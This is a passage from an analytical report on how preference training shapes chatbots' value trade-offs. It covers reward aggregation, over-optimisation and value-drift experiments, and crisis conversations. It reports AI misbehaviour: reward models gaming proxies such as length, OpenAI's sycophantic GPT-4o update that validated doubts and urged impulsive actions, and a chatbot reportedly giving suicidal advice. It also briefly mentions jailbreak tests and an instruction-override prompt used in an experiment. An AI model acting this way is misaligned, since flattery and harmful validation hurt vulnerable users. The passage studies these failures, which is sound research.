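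Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.2 for A means that 55 raters in 100 choose A, and a lead of 0.1 for B means that 47 or 48 choose A. So when the scores are this close, A can go from the usual reply to an occasional one if seven or eight raters in every 100 switch to B, the cautious answer.

Changing w has little effect when one answer scores much higher than the other. If A is replaced with an answer that scores 0.9 for help and 0.7 for caution, the order flips only at w = 5. With β at 0.1, raising w from 0.5 to 1 lowers that answer's share only from 98.9% to 98.2%. A test made up mostly of easy questions like this one could therefore miss a change that is obvious on hard ones.

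A reward model normally returns only the total. The rankings and the training together determine w, and nobody at the company enters a value for it.

### Raters who disagree

Raters differ in how much of one quality they would give up for another, but the developer needs a single score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports the argument that this disagreement is irreducible, so a developer can't recover one true preference and has to choose how to combine the different ones. In standard preference training, developers combine them by default through the Bradley-Terry formula.

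*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, by default, the formula orders answers by a voting rule called the Borda count if it has unlimited rankings and can give each answer any score. An answer's Borda count is the average chance that a rater prefers it to another answer. It depends on how many raters prefer the answer, but not directly on how much they care.

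Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the 20% of users who are poor each gain 10 units of benefit from the information, and the other 80% each lose 1 unit from having to skip it. The average gain is 1.2 units per user. But only 20% of raters choose the answer that mentions the grant, so that answer's reward score is 1.4 lower than the other's. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before training and β is 0.5, it mentions the grant about 6% of the time after training.

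Ignoring how strongly people feel can be reasonable, because catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda rule favours compromise answers that no group strongly objects to, and that critics complain this rewards blandness.

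Which answer scores higher can depend on what other answers are in the comparison. Suppose 55 raters in 100 prefer the direct Answer A to the cautious Answer B. If those are the only two answers, A scores higher. Now add Answer C, a clumsier wording of B that every rater ranks just below B. Raters prefer A to each of the other answers 55% of the time. They prefer B to A 45% of the time and B to C every time, an average of 72.5%. B now scores higher, although no rater has changed their preference between A and B. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less influence to answers with many near-duplicates, but it requires the developer to decide when two answers count as similar.

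Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when raters follow different instructions. They trained reward models on Anthropic's public dataset, in which half the rankings are based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness rankings scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52.4% of cases. Training only on the harmlessness rankings reduced this to 3.7%, but that model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases. Nobody had chosen that rate as the right balance, and a different mix of rankings would probably have produced a different one.

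Individual raters also had a lot of freedom. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it largely let crowdworkers rely on their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful.

### Situations the rankings leave out

A reward model has to score prompts and answers that no rater saw. Halpern and colleagues list three ways it must generalize: to new answers, to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to everyone else who will use the chatbot.

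Suppose the company's raters compared replies about hobbies, exams and break-ups, and the warmer reply was always safer to the same degree. Those rankings cannot separate the value of warmth from the value of caution, because a reward model that counts only warmth fits them just as well as one that counts both. When the dizzy user writes in, the exchange rate between warmth and caution therefore depends on what the reward model learned in its own pre-training and on chance details of how it was fitted. Hacker and Holweg give an example of such a gap, in which developers leave psychological warning signs out of the feedback.

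Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers from two safety datasets against 21 principles. The principles conflicted in only 15% to 20% of the pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that applied favoured the same answer or none favoured either, so those pairs gave no information about which principle should take priority.

Where its training data leaves a gap, a reward model can also rely on a convenient proxy for what raters valued. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives length as an example. If raters usually preferred the longer of two answers because it was more thorough, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. Training will then produce longer answers that are no more useful.

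Sometimes the generalisation overrides rankings that the reward model did see. Halpern and colleagues prove that a reward model can score one answer below another even though every rater preferred it. Their proof covers a simple reward model that adds up fixed features of each answer. Because the same few numbers must fit all the comparisons, many comparisons about one feature can outweigh a unanimous one about another. The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish how often they occur in large networks, though later work extended it to richer reward models.

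### Optimising an imperfect score

If the divergence penalty is too weak, training can push the model towards rare answers, such as strings of endearments, that score well only because the reward model overrates them. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates it with three answers. The reference model gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third only 2%, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The flawed score is 60% acceptability and 40% some irrelevant quality. Suppose that the irrelevant quality is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, so the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The optimum formula then gives these results:

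| β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 40% | 3% | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.47 |

Moderate training improves the chatbot because the score is correct for the two common answers. Heavy training makes it much worse than it was at the start, even though the average flawed score rises at every step.

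Experiments have found the same pattern. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the best-known ones, published by Gao and colleagues in 2023. Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters so that they could measure true quality exactly. As the trained model diverged from its starting point, its gold score first rose with the square root of the divergence and then stalled or fell.

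Aouad and colleagues asked how the safe amount of training depends on the amount of feedback. In a simplified model where the true quality of answers follows a bell curve, they prove that the average gain in quality cannot exceed

σ × √( 2 × min[ K, log(1 + 2pM) ] ).

Here σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the permitted divergence from the reference model, M is the number of ranked pairs, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given message. For the part with K, the proof shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This limit is lowest when t is √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The part with M holds because M pairs contain at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. The company can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those, and the quality of the best answer rises very slowly as the collection grows.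 When p is 1, going from 10,000 pairs to a million raises the ceiling by only about 21%.

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so a company with few rankings gains nothing from letting its model drift further and risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern with up to 300,000 comparisons and found that it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. However, a reward model with 70 billion weights produced their gold scores, and human raters may be less consistent.

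Over-optimisation depends on whether a score's errors favour particular kinds of answer, as they would if an AI judge gave higher scores to answers that used pet names. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a score is too high by the same amount for every answer, it still ranks them all correctly, and no amount of optimisation will make the answers worse.

### Proposed remedies and their limits

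The company could train one reward model for help and another for caution, then add their scores using a w it chooses. This works only if the company knows which value each ranking was about. The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, which Buyl and colleagues studied, has separate labels for the more helpful answer and the safer one, but many datasets record just a single preference. The two scores also lack a common scale. Stronger agreement among raters produces larger gaps in score, so if they agree more about help than about caution, a w of 1 will favour help.

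For data without such labels, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that returns a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or had different aims. They judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, which marks down contested answers. With this rule, the better of their two versions preferred the harmful answer in 13.4% of the jailbreak cases, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary combined model. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. They tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained on them, and someone still has to choose the 1% cutoff.

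A developer can set a limit instead of a rate. If the company asks for the most helpful answer with a caution score of at least 0.5, only Answer B qualifies, however helpful A is. If it lowers the limit to 0.2, A wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to people with conflicting preferences, and derives ways to maximise total benefit while capping the harm to any person or group. The method assumes a fixed set of features captures what each person wants. It also measures a person's average outcome over all the questions the model will face, so one very bad answer could still fall within the cap.

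Other proposals change the feedback. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater is not enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split into two passionate camps, but two are enough under certain assumptions. They also describe Nash learning, which trains the model without a single score to give answers that people would prefer to those of any rival model. This handles cases where one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, though near-duplicate answers can still distort the result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that collecting new rankings as the model changes slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. The survey also reports over-optimisation in methods such as DPO, so dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

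Written priorities are the easiest remedy for an outsider to inspect. The company could write that safety comes before warmth whenever the two conflict, and have an AI judge rank answers accordingly. The judge would still have to decide whether the dizzy user's message involves such a conflict. Buyl and colleagues argue that adding principles covers more cases but creates more conflicts between principles. More specific principles, they argue, conflict less but leave more cases uncovered. They add that constitutional AI applies one principle at a time, so it doesn't settle what should happen when two principles conflict.

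Buyl and colleagues found that reward models trained on human rankings could closely match the raters' order of priorities, but that reinforcement learning with those reward models did not reliably produce chatbots with the same order. They tested two fairly small models by asking each chatbot which of two answers was better, rather than by examining what it wrote itself.

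## How far preference training moves a model's values in experiments

A chatbot may not adopt its reward model's priorities, so researchers have to measure the chatbot's own values. The cleanest way is to ask a model the same questions immediately before and after preference training. Some studies instead compare a base model with a finished assistant, but any difference could just as well come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

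In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues followed models through both stages. They chose 550 questions on 11 contested topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty, from a collection written by people in 75 countries. At regular intervals during training, they had the model answer every question five times. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral, and the researchers used the average over a topic's 50 questions as the model's value on that topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 classifications and agreed with 92%.

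The experiments started from base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 with 3 to 8 billion weights. For the smallest Llama, SFT on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Nearly all of this change occurred in the first 9% of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, barely raised the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive answer by 15 points. Both models moved towards their training data, as 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples supported immigration. Developers use these datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views.

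In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced answer. Bhatia and colleagues trace the refusals to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Part of the apparent effect of SFT may therefore come from GPT-3.5's preference training, copied through its answers.

### Rankings that separate values and rankings that don't

Bhatia and colleagues then trained these models further on two popular sets of rankings, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. They conclude that preference training caused little or no drift in values, although with UltraFeedback, support for climate action rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 points under SimPO. Almost all of this increase came from a drop in neutral answers.

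They attribute the generally small shifts to the data. The chosen and rejected answers in these datasets mostly take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. If both answers in a pair are neutral on abortion, training on that pair doesn't push the model towards either side. But even a slight imbalance in stance can matter, because when the penalty for diverging from the original model is weak, training can turn a small gap in scores into a large difference in behaviour.

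To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a larger Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They trained some models with the supportive answers labeled as chosen, and others with the labels reversed. The table shows by how many percentage points the probability of a supportive answer changed. The figures for the synthetic data are for the smallest Llama after SFT on WildChat, and the UltraFeedback figures appear to be for the same model.

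| Topic | Rankings | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | UltraFeedback | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Abortion | Synthetic, supportive answer chosen | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Immigration | UltraFeedback | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Immigration | Synthetic, supportive answer chosen | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Climate action | UltraFeedback | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| Climate action | Synthetic, supportive answer chosen | +5 | +44 | +24 |

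The explanation fits the DPO results well. With the labels reversed, DPO raised the same model's opposition to abortion by 90 percentage points, so at least nine in ten of its answers ended up opposed. The explanation fits PPO and SimPO much less well, because on immigration and climate both methods moved the model further with ordinary rankings than with rankings written to separate the two sides. One reason may be that UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs, and every run went through its data three times.

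Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, searched six public datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, for pairs in which one answer was clearly closer to a particular value. The 66 values they looked for came from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, and they found enough pairs (4,000 per value) for 49 of them. They used SFT to train four Olmo and Qwen base models on examples unrelated to these values, then used DPO to train a separate copy of each model on each value. DPO consistently moved each copy towards the value it was trained on.

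They measured this in 11,188 written scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Choosing between those actions is closer to making a trade-off than taking a stance on abortion is. Their score divides the change in how often a model sides with a value by the largest change possible in that direction. If a model sided with caution in 60% of the relevant scenarios before training on warmth and 45% after, its score for caution would be (0.45 − 0.60) / 0.60, or −0.25.

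Training on one value also shifted others, and the descriptions of the values barely helped predict which. The similarity between two descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effect of one value on the other. The correlation was 0.45 for the similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied the two values. The companion company therefore couldn't tell from the word "warmth" what else its rankings would change. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic and more often wrong.

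These results support Hacker and Holweg's claim that feedback training can reshape a model's trade-offs, but they give less support to the idea that it generally does, because the size of the shift depends heavily on what the rankings contain. A company that ranks answers for warmth has chosen pairs of answers that differ in warmth, so its case is closer to the experiments with large shifts.

### The algorithm and its settings

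DPO appeared to have a far larger effect than PPO in the synthetic experiment, but Bhatia and colleagues ran it at a learning rate of 0.00001, 20 times the rate they used for PPO and SimPO. They followed the recommended settings for each method, which makes the runs realistic. However, the different learning rates make it impossible to tell how much of the difference in effect comes from the algorithm itself.

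They attribute PPO's small effect to the divergence penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger drifts. Yet PPO had a large effect on models first trained on Alpaca. When the opposing answers were the preferred ones, it raised the smallest Llama's opposition to progressive economic policy by 54 points, compared with 31 for DPO, and lowered its support for gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights by 53 points, compared with 45. These figures may be wrong, because the appendix gives identical shifts for a Qwen model on every topic and with every algorithm, so at least one of the two sets is presumably a copying error.

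Bhatia and colleagues report that a larger β led to larger shifts with DPO, although the formula for the optimum implies that it should lead to smaller ones. The formula describes training run to completion, and these runs may have stopped well before that point.

*Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) compares DPO and SFT more evenly. It studies how people explain events in their lives and how a chatbot can help them reframe those explanations. The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model with SFT on the preferred answers alone, and separately with DPO on the full pairs, keeping the other settings the same. An AI judge's average score for coping rose from 3.51 to 3.66 after SFT and to 4.21 after DPO. Coherence fell slightly with SFT and rose slightly with DPO. This is evidence against any general rule that preference training changes a model less than SFT does, although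 a way of talking about setbacks isn't a moral value, and settings that suit one method may not suit the other. In *Geometry of Values* (2026), both methods taught small Llama models to take a chosen side between two ethical values. After SFT the models took that side in over 90% of questions written by people, and DPO did only slightly worse.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the training data most tightly, in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. From these they built 11 training sets, in which the share of examples with one group's answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion weights, always starting with SFT. Some runs ended there, while others continued with DPO, GRPO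 or both, in either order.

On questions covered in training, every sequence exaggerated the imbalance in the data. For instance, if 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, the trained model sided with Democrats more than 70% of the time. The exaggeration was weakest when training ended with GRPO, and shrank when the models reasoned before answering. On questions not covered in training, the models shifted in the same direction, but less.

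The optimum formula predicts this exaggeration for DPO. If 70% of rankings favour one answer, its score is log(70/30), or 0.85, higher than the other's. With β at 1, a model that started evenly split between the two answers would end up giving the favoured one exactly 70% of the time. That share would rise to 84% with β at 0.5 and to more than 99.9% with β at 0.1.

### What earlier training leaves behind

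Liu, Xu and colleagues also tested whether further training could remove a preference. They first used SFT to give 11 copies of Llama different political leanings, from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mix of answers moved all the copies back to the middle, but DPO on evenly split rankings left them close to the leanings they had after the first round.

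The formula accounts for this too. Evenly split rankings give both answers the same score, so the optimal model keeps the old odds. Suppose a model gives the Democratic answer 90% of the time, or at odds of 9 to 1. With β at 0.5, making the two answers equally likely requires the Republican answer to score 0.5 × log 9, or about 1.1, higher. For that gap, raters would have to choose the Republican answer three times out of four. If the companion company starts from a cautious chat version and its raters are evenly divided about caution, the formula implies that most of the caution will remain.

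GRPO was even less effective at bringing the model back to the middle, and from some starting points no mix of data did so. This could be because the model almost never gave the opposing answer, since reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces.

Earlier training also affected how easily a final preference could be overturned. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training. When a prompt told these models to disregard earlier instructions and give the Republican answer, 39% of the relevant answers flipped if the first stage had left the model neutral, but only 14% if it had already made the model lean Democratic. Scaling back the weight changes from the last stage flipped 59% of answers if the first stage had made the model lean Republican, and 1% if both stages had pushed it towards the Democrats. Two models that give similar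 answers can therefore be affected very differently by the next modification.

Preferences even spread through unrelated data. Liu, Xu and colleagues had their politically trained models answer other kinds of question, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the leanings of the model that had supplied the answers. This makes it more plausible that WildChat passed on some effects of GPT-3.5's preference training. It also makes it harder to tell which stage set a model's values, since they may come from someone else's preference training even if the model's developer did none.

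Differences in pre-training may show up only after preference training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares copies of a small Olmo model that were trained on different text late in pre-training. After SFT, the copy given safety-related text refused requests about as often as two other copies. After DPO, the difference in refusals was statistically significant. With only three runs of each kind, the lack of a significant difference after SFT is weak evidence that the models were alike. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a version pre-trained on about 4 trillion tokens, the benefit of the safety text fell from 9.1 percentage points to about half a point. Large commercial models have had at least that much pre-training, so the effect may not matter for them.

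### Honesty against kindness

Murthy and colleagues measured a trade-off directly, using the politeness model and the cake with a star rating. The politeness model gives each phrase a total score of

a × information + b × kindness + c × presentation.

Information is the logarithm of the probability that a listener would infer the correct number of stars. Kindness is the average number of stars the listener would infer. Presentation measures how clearly the phrase conveys the balance between information and kindness that the speaker wants to appear to strike. The speaker is more likely to choose a phrase with a higher weighted total, and Murthy and colleagues estimate the weights a, b and c.

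Suppose a cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" gives one star a probability of 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars on average. If the listener hears "amazing" instead, the probability of one star is 0.01 and the average is 4.8 stars. "Terrible" therefore scores 4.4 higher on information, measured by the natural log of the probability, and 3.6 lower on kindness, measured by the average number of stars. Leaving presentation aside, a speaker would lie about the cake only if b, the weight on kindness, were more than about 1.2 times a, the weight on information.

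A separate number describes the balance the speaker wants to project, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. It was 0.49 for people trying to be informative and 0.37 for people trying to be kind. Commercial chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI changed much more than people did when a prompt gave them the same goals. When prompted to make someone feel good, for instance, the chatbots put a lot of weight on seeming kind and less on being informative or actually kind, a pattern that Murthy and colleagues associate with sycophancy.

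In their training experiment, Murthy and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using DPO or PPO, for eight combinations in all. Both models had already had their makers' instruction training, so the set-up resembles a company modifying a finished chat model. Each run began with SFT on the preferred answers, followed by one pass of preference training, during which the researchers estimated the trade-offs at regular intervals.

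The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training. As expected, training on UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, led to more weight on information, and training on HH-RLHF led to more weight on kindness. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did in every combination, and the two models did not converge. The algorithm mattered less, except that PPO brought the projected balance to about 0.7 in all four cases, whereas DPO took Qwen almost to 1 and left Llama more balanced.

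Murthy and colleagues conclude that the choice of starting model may matter more than the rankings or the algorithm. Their design probably understates the effects of the other two, because every run had only one pass of preference training and the reward model for PPO had learned from parts of both datasets, which would make the results more alike. With only two starting models, they also can't tell whether the lasting difference came from pre-training or from what each developer did afterwards.

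### Base models against finished assistants

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, studied omission bias, a tendency to favour inaction over action. According to the preprint, their first study gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and 285 people in the United States. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good, and favoured inaction more strongly when a moral rule conflicted with the best overall outcome.

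In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Someone who asks "Should I tell her?" and someone who asks "Should I keep it from her?" could both get a no, and so receive opposite advice. Both biases appeared again with everyday dilemmas from Reddit. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the human participants showed neither bias on these dilemmas.

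In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models to be chatbots. This is useful evidence about post-training as a whole, but it doesn't show which stage is responsible. A bias towards inaction could come from raters who mark down any answer that recommends a harmful act, or from SFT on thousands of refusals like those in WildChat.

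In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update, a Google DeepMind team used Gemini's SFT data to train a model that had only been pre-trained. Contrary to their expectations, they found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties came from the combination of pre-training and SFT, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. They warn that the finding may not apply to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. It also covers only one developer's reinforcement learning, and a company that trained the same model on rankings for warmth could get a very different result.

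Knowing which training stage a trait comes from doesn't necessarily make it easy to remove. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that deleting SFT examples with an undesirable trait, such as negative emotion or confusion about the date, often worked surprisingly badly.

### How the measure affects the answer

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to trivial changes in wording, such as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They argue that earlier conclusions about the moral judgements of language models can't be upheld.

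Keeping the wording the same before and after training solves only part of this problem, because training can change how sensitive a model is to the way a question is presented. Before SFT, the Llama models in *Geometry of Values* strongly favoured options in certain positions, and SFT removed this bias. Anyone comparing the models before and after training could mistake that change for a new ethical preference. Murthy and colleagues shuffled the options for every question, which removes the effect of position from the average.

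Free-form answers create a different problem for interpreting the climate results in *Value Drifts*. When training on UltraFeedback raised support for climate action by 20 or 27 points, the model may have come to favor climate action more, or it may have refused less often and taken the side it would already have taken if it had answered. The second explanation is quite plausible because most of the neutral conversations in the model's SFT data were refusals. If it is correct, Bhatia and colleagues could be right that preference training barely changed the model's views on climate, even though it noticeably changed how much caution the model gave up to be helpful.

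## What changes in sensitive situations, such as a user in crisis

If a chatbot becomes slightly more willing to take sides on climate policy, few users will be harmed. The risk is greater when a user tells the companion chatbot, "You're the only one who understands me. Everyone else would be better off without me." The warmest reply might agree that they have a special bond, while a careful reply would ask whether the user is safe and suggest contacting a crisis line or a friend, even though the user may feel rejected.

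A situation counts as sensitive here if a bad answer could do serious harm, the model's learned values would lead to different answers, and the training data contains few similar examples. These conditions make one another worse, because rankings of everyday chats can fail to settle how the model should balance warmth and safety in a crisis, when that balance matters most.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the companion company drew 100,000 messages at random from similar traffic for its raters, only about 50 would involve suicidal thoughts or intent. Many people can still be affected. OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal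 planning or intent, which would be 750,000 people among 500 million weekly users.

### How an average hides a change

Suppose the companion chatbot receives a million messages, of which 500 come from users with suicidal thoughts. Before the warmth training, it replies badly to 5% of ordinary messages and 5% of crisis messages. Afterwards, it replies badly to 4.9% of ordinary messages and 50% of crisis messages.

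| Messages | Number | Bad replies before | Bad replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999,500 | 49,975 | 48,976 |
| Crisis | 500 | 25 | 250 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 50,000 (5.00%) | 49,226 (4.92%) |

The overall score has improved, although the chatbot now fails ten times as many people in crisis. Testing a random sample won't help much either, because a sample of 2,000 messages contains one crisis message on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

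Training maximises the average reward over all messages, so the same arithmetic applies. If a change to the weights loses 10 points of reward on every crisis message but gains 0.01 on every other message, the average still rises by about 0.005. Training would favour that change even if the reward model scored every crisis reply correctly.

Testing crisis messages separately would help, but they are hard to find. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 99% of crisis messages and 99% of ordinary ones. Out of the million messages, it will flag 495 real crises and 9,995 false alarms, so about 95% of the flagged messages will be harmless. OpenAI compares its detection problem to screening for a rare disease and warns that small differences in method can change its estimates a lot. For this reason, it also tests its models on conversations selected as likely to draw out bad answers. Failure rates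 on those tests are a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how one of its updates went wrong. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

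According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and tried to please them by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem for users' mental health and make them emotionally over-reliant on the chatbot.

OpenAI says its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

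A small change in the weights can be enough. Suppose a user announces that he will resign tonight by insulting his boss in an email to the whole company. The primary signal scores a reply that cheers him on 0.5 points below one that suggests sleeping on it, and the user-rating signal scores it 0.5 points above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the cheering reply is 0.3 points behind. If it has 45%, the cheering reply is 0.05 points ahead. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gave both replies equally often, the cheering reply's share would go from 5% to 62%. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI's two accounts don't give the real weights.)

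Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI did check answers to questions about suicide and health, but the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. Users who want encouragement for a bad idea aren't malicious, and they may well give an encouraging answer a thumbs-up.

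The user trial was also poorly suited to finding this fault, because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the source of the new reward signal. If those ratings favour flattery, a model trained on them will do well in a trial that relies on them. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to its testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release.

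The episode shows that a developer can make a widely used model noticeably more sycophantic without seeing it in its usual tests. It's weaker evidence that the ratings were responsible, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier chats, and described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment in which OpenAI trained the same model without the new signal, which would be needed to separate the causes.

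### Training a model to respond better

Six months later, OpenAI reported a large change in the other direction. On 3 October 2025 it updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to users in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors helped with the research by writing ideal answers, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach.

OpenAI measured the results in three ways. It estimated how much less often answers in real conversations fell short of its guidelines. It asked clinicians to compare the new model's answers with GPT-4o's in difficult conversations. It also had automated graders score the new and previous versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

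| Area | Fall in poor answers, real conversations | Fall in poor answers compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Answers meeting OpenAI's guidelines, automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports a test of general knowledge, on which accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. In the same update, the share of acceptable answers on OpenAI's mental-health test more than tripled, so anyone who looked only at the general-knowledge test would have thought the model had barely changed.

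All of these figures come from OpenAI, which wrote the guidelines, built the graders and recruited the clinicians. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of answers, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. They compared the new model with GPT-4o, not the previous GPT-5, so their results can't isolate the effect of the October update.

The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built the new mental-health and emotional-reliance tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old model's score is low by design. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of messages, but on different ones. If a developer tests both only on the messages that the first model got wrong, the first will score 0% and the second 100%, although neither is better overall. This selection effect can't explain the estimated improvement in real conversations, but that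 estimate depends on how well OpenAI can find rare conversations among many ordinary ones.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from preference training. OpenAI says it post-trained the model and changed the product around it. The clinicians' ideal answers would suit supervised fine-tuning, and their ratings would suit preference training. OpenAI also made crisis hotlines easier to reach and sent some sensitive conversations to safer models, neither of which requires changing a model's weights.

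In May 2026 OpenAI addressed warning signs that build up gradually. An ordinary question about medicines can be a warning sign if the user said an hour earlier that they wanted to die. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that safe answers improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so if the 50% is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

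Some risks become visible only across separate conversations. For these, OpenAI had another model write short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can consult when relevant to a serious safety concern. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe answers improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to use this kind of context, so these results again reflect changes to both the weights and the surrounding system.

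### The chatbot without warning signs

Hacker and Holweg's third reason for treating feedback training as a substantial modification rests on an example of the opposite failure, in which a chatbot gives suicidal advice after feedback training that did not include psychological warning signs. They write that this "apparently" happened in a case involving Character.AI. They cite a 2024 *New York Times* article for the case and a general survey of the limitations of RLHF for the cause.

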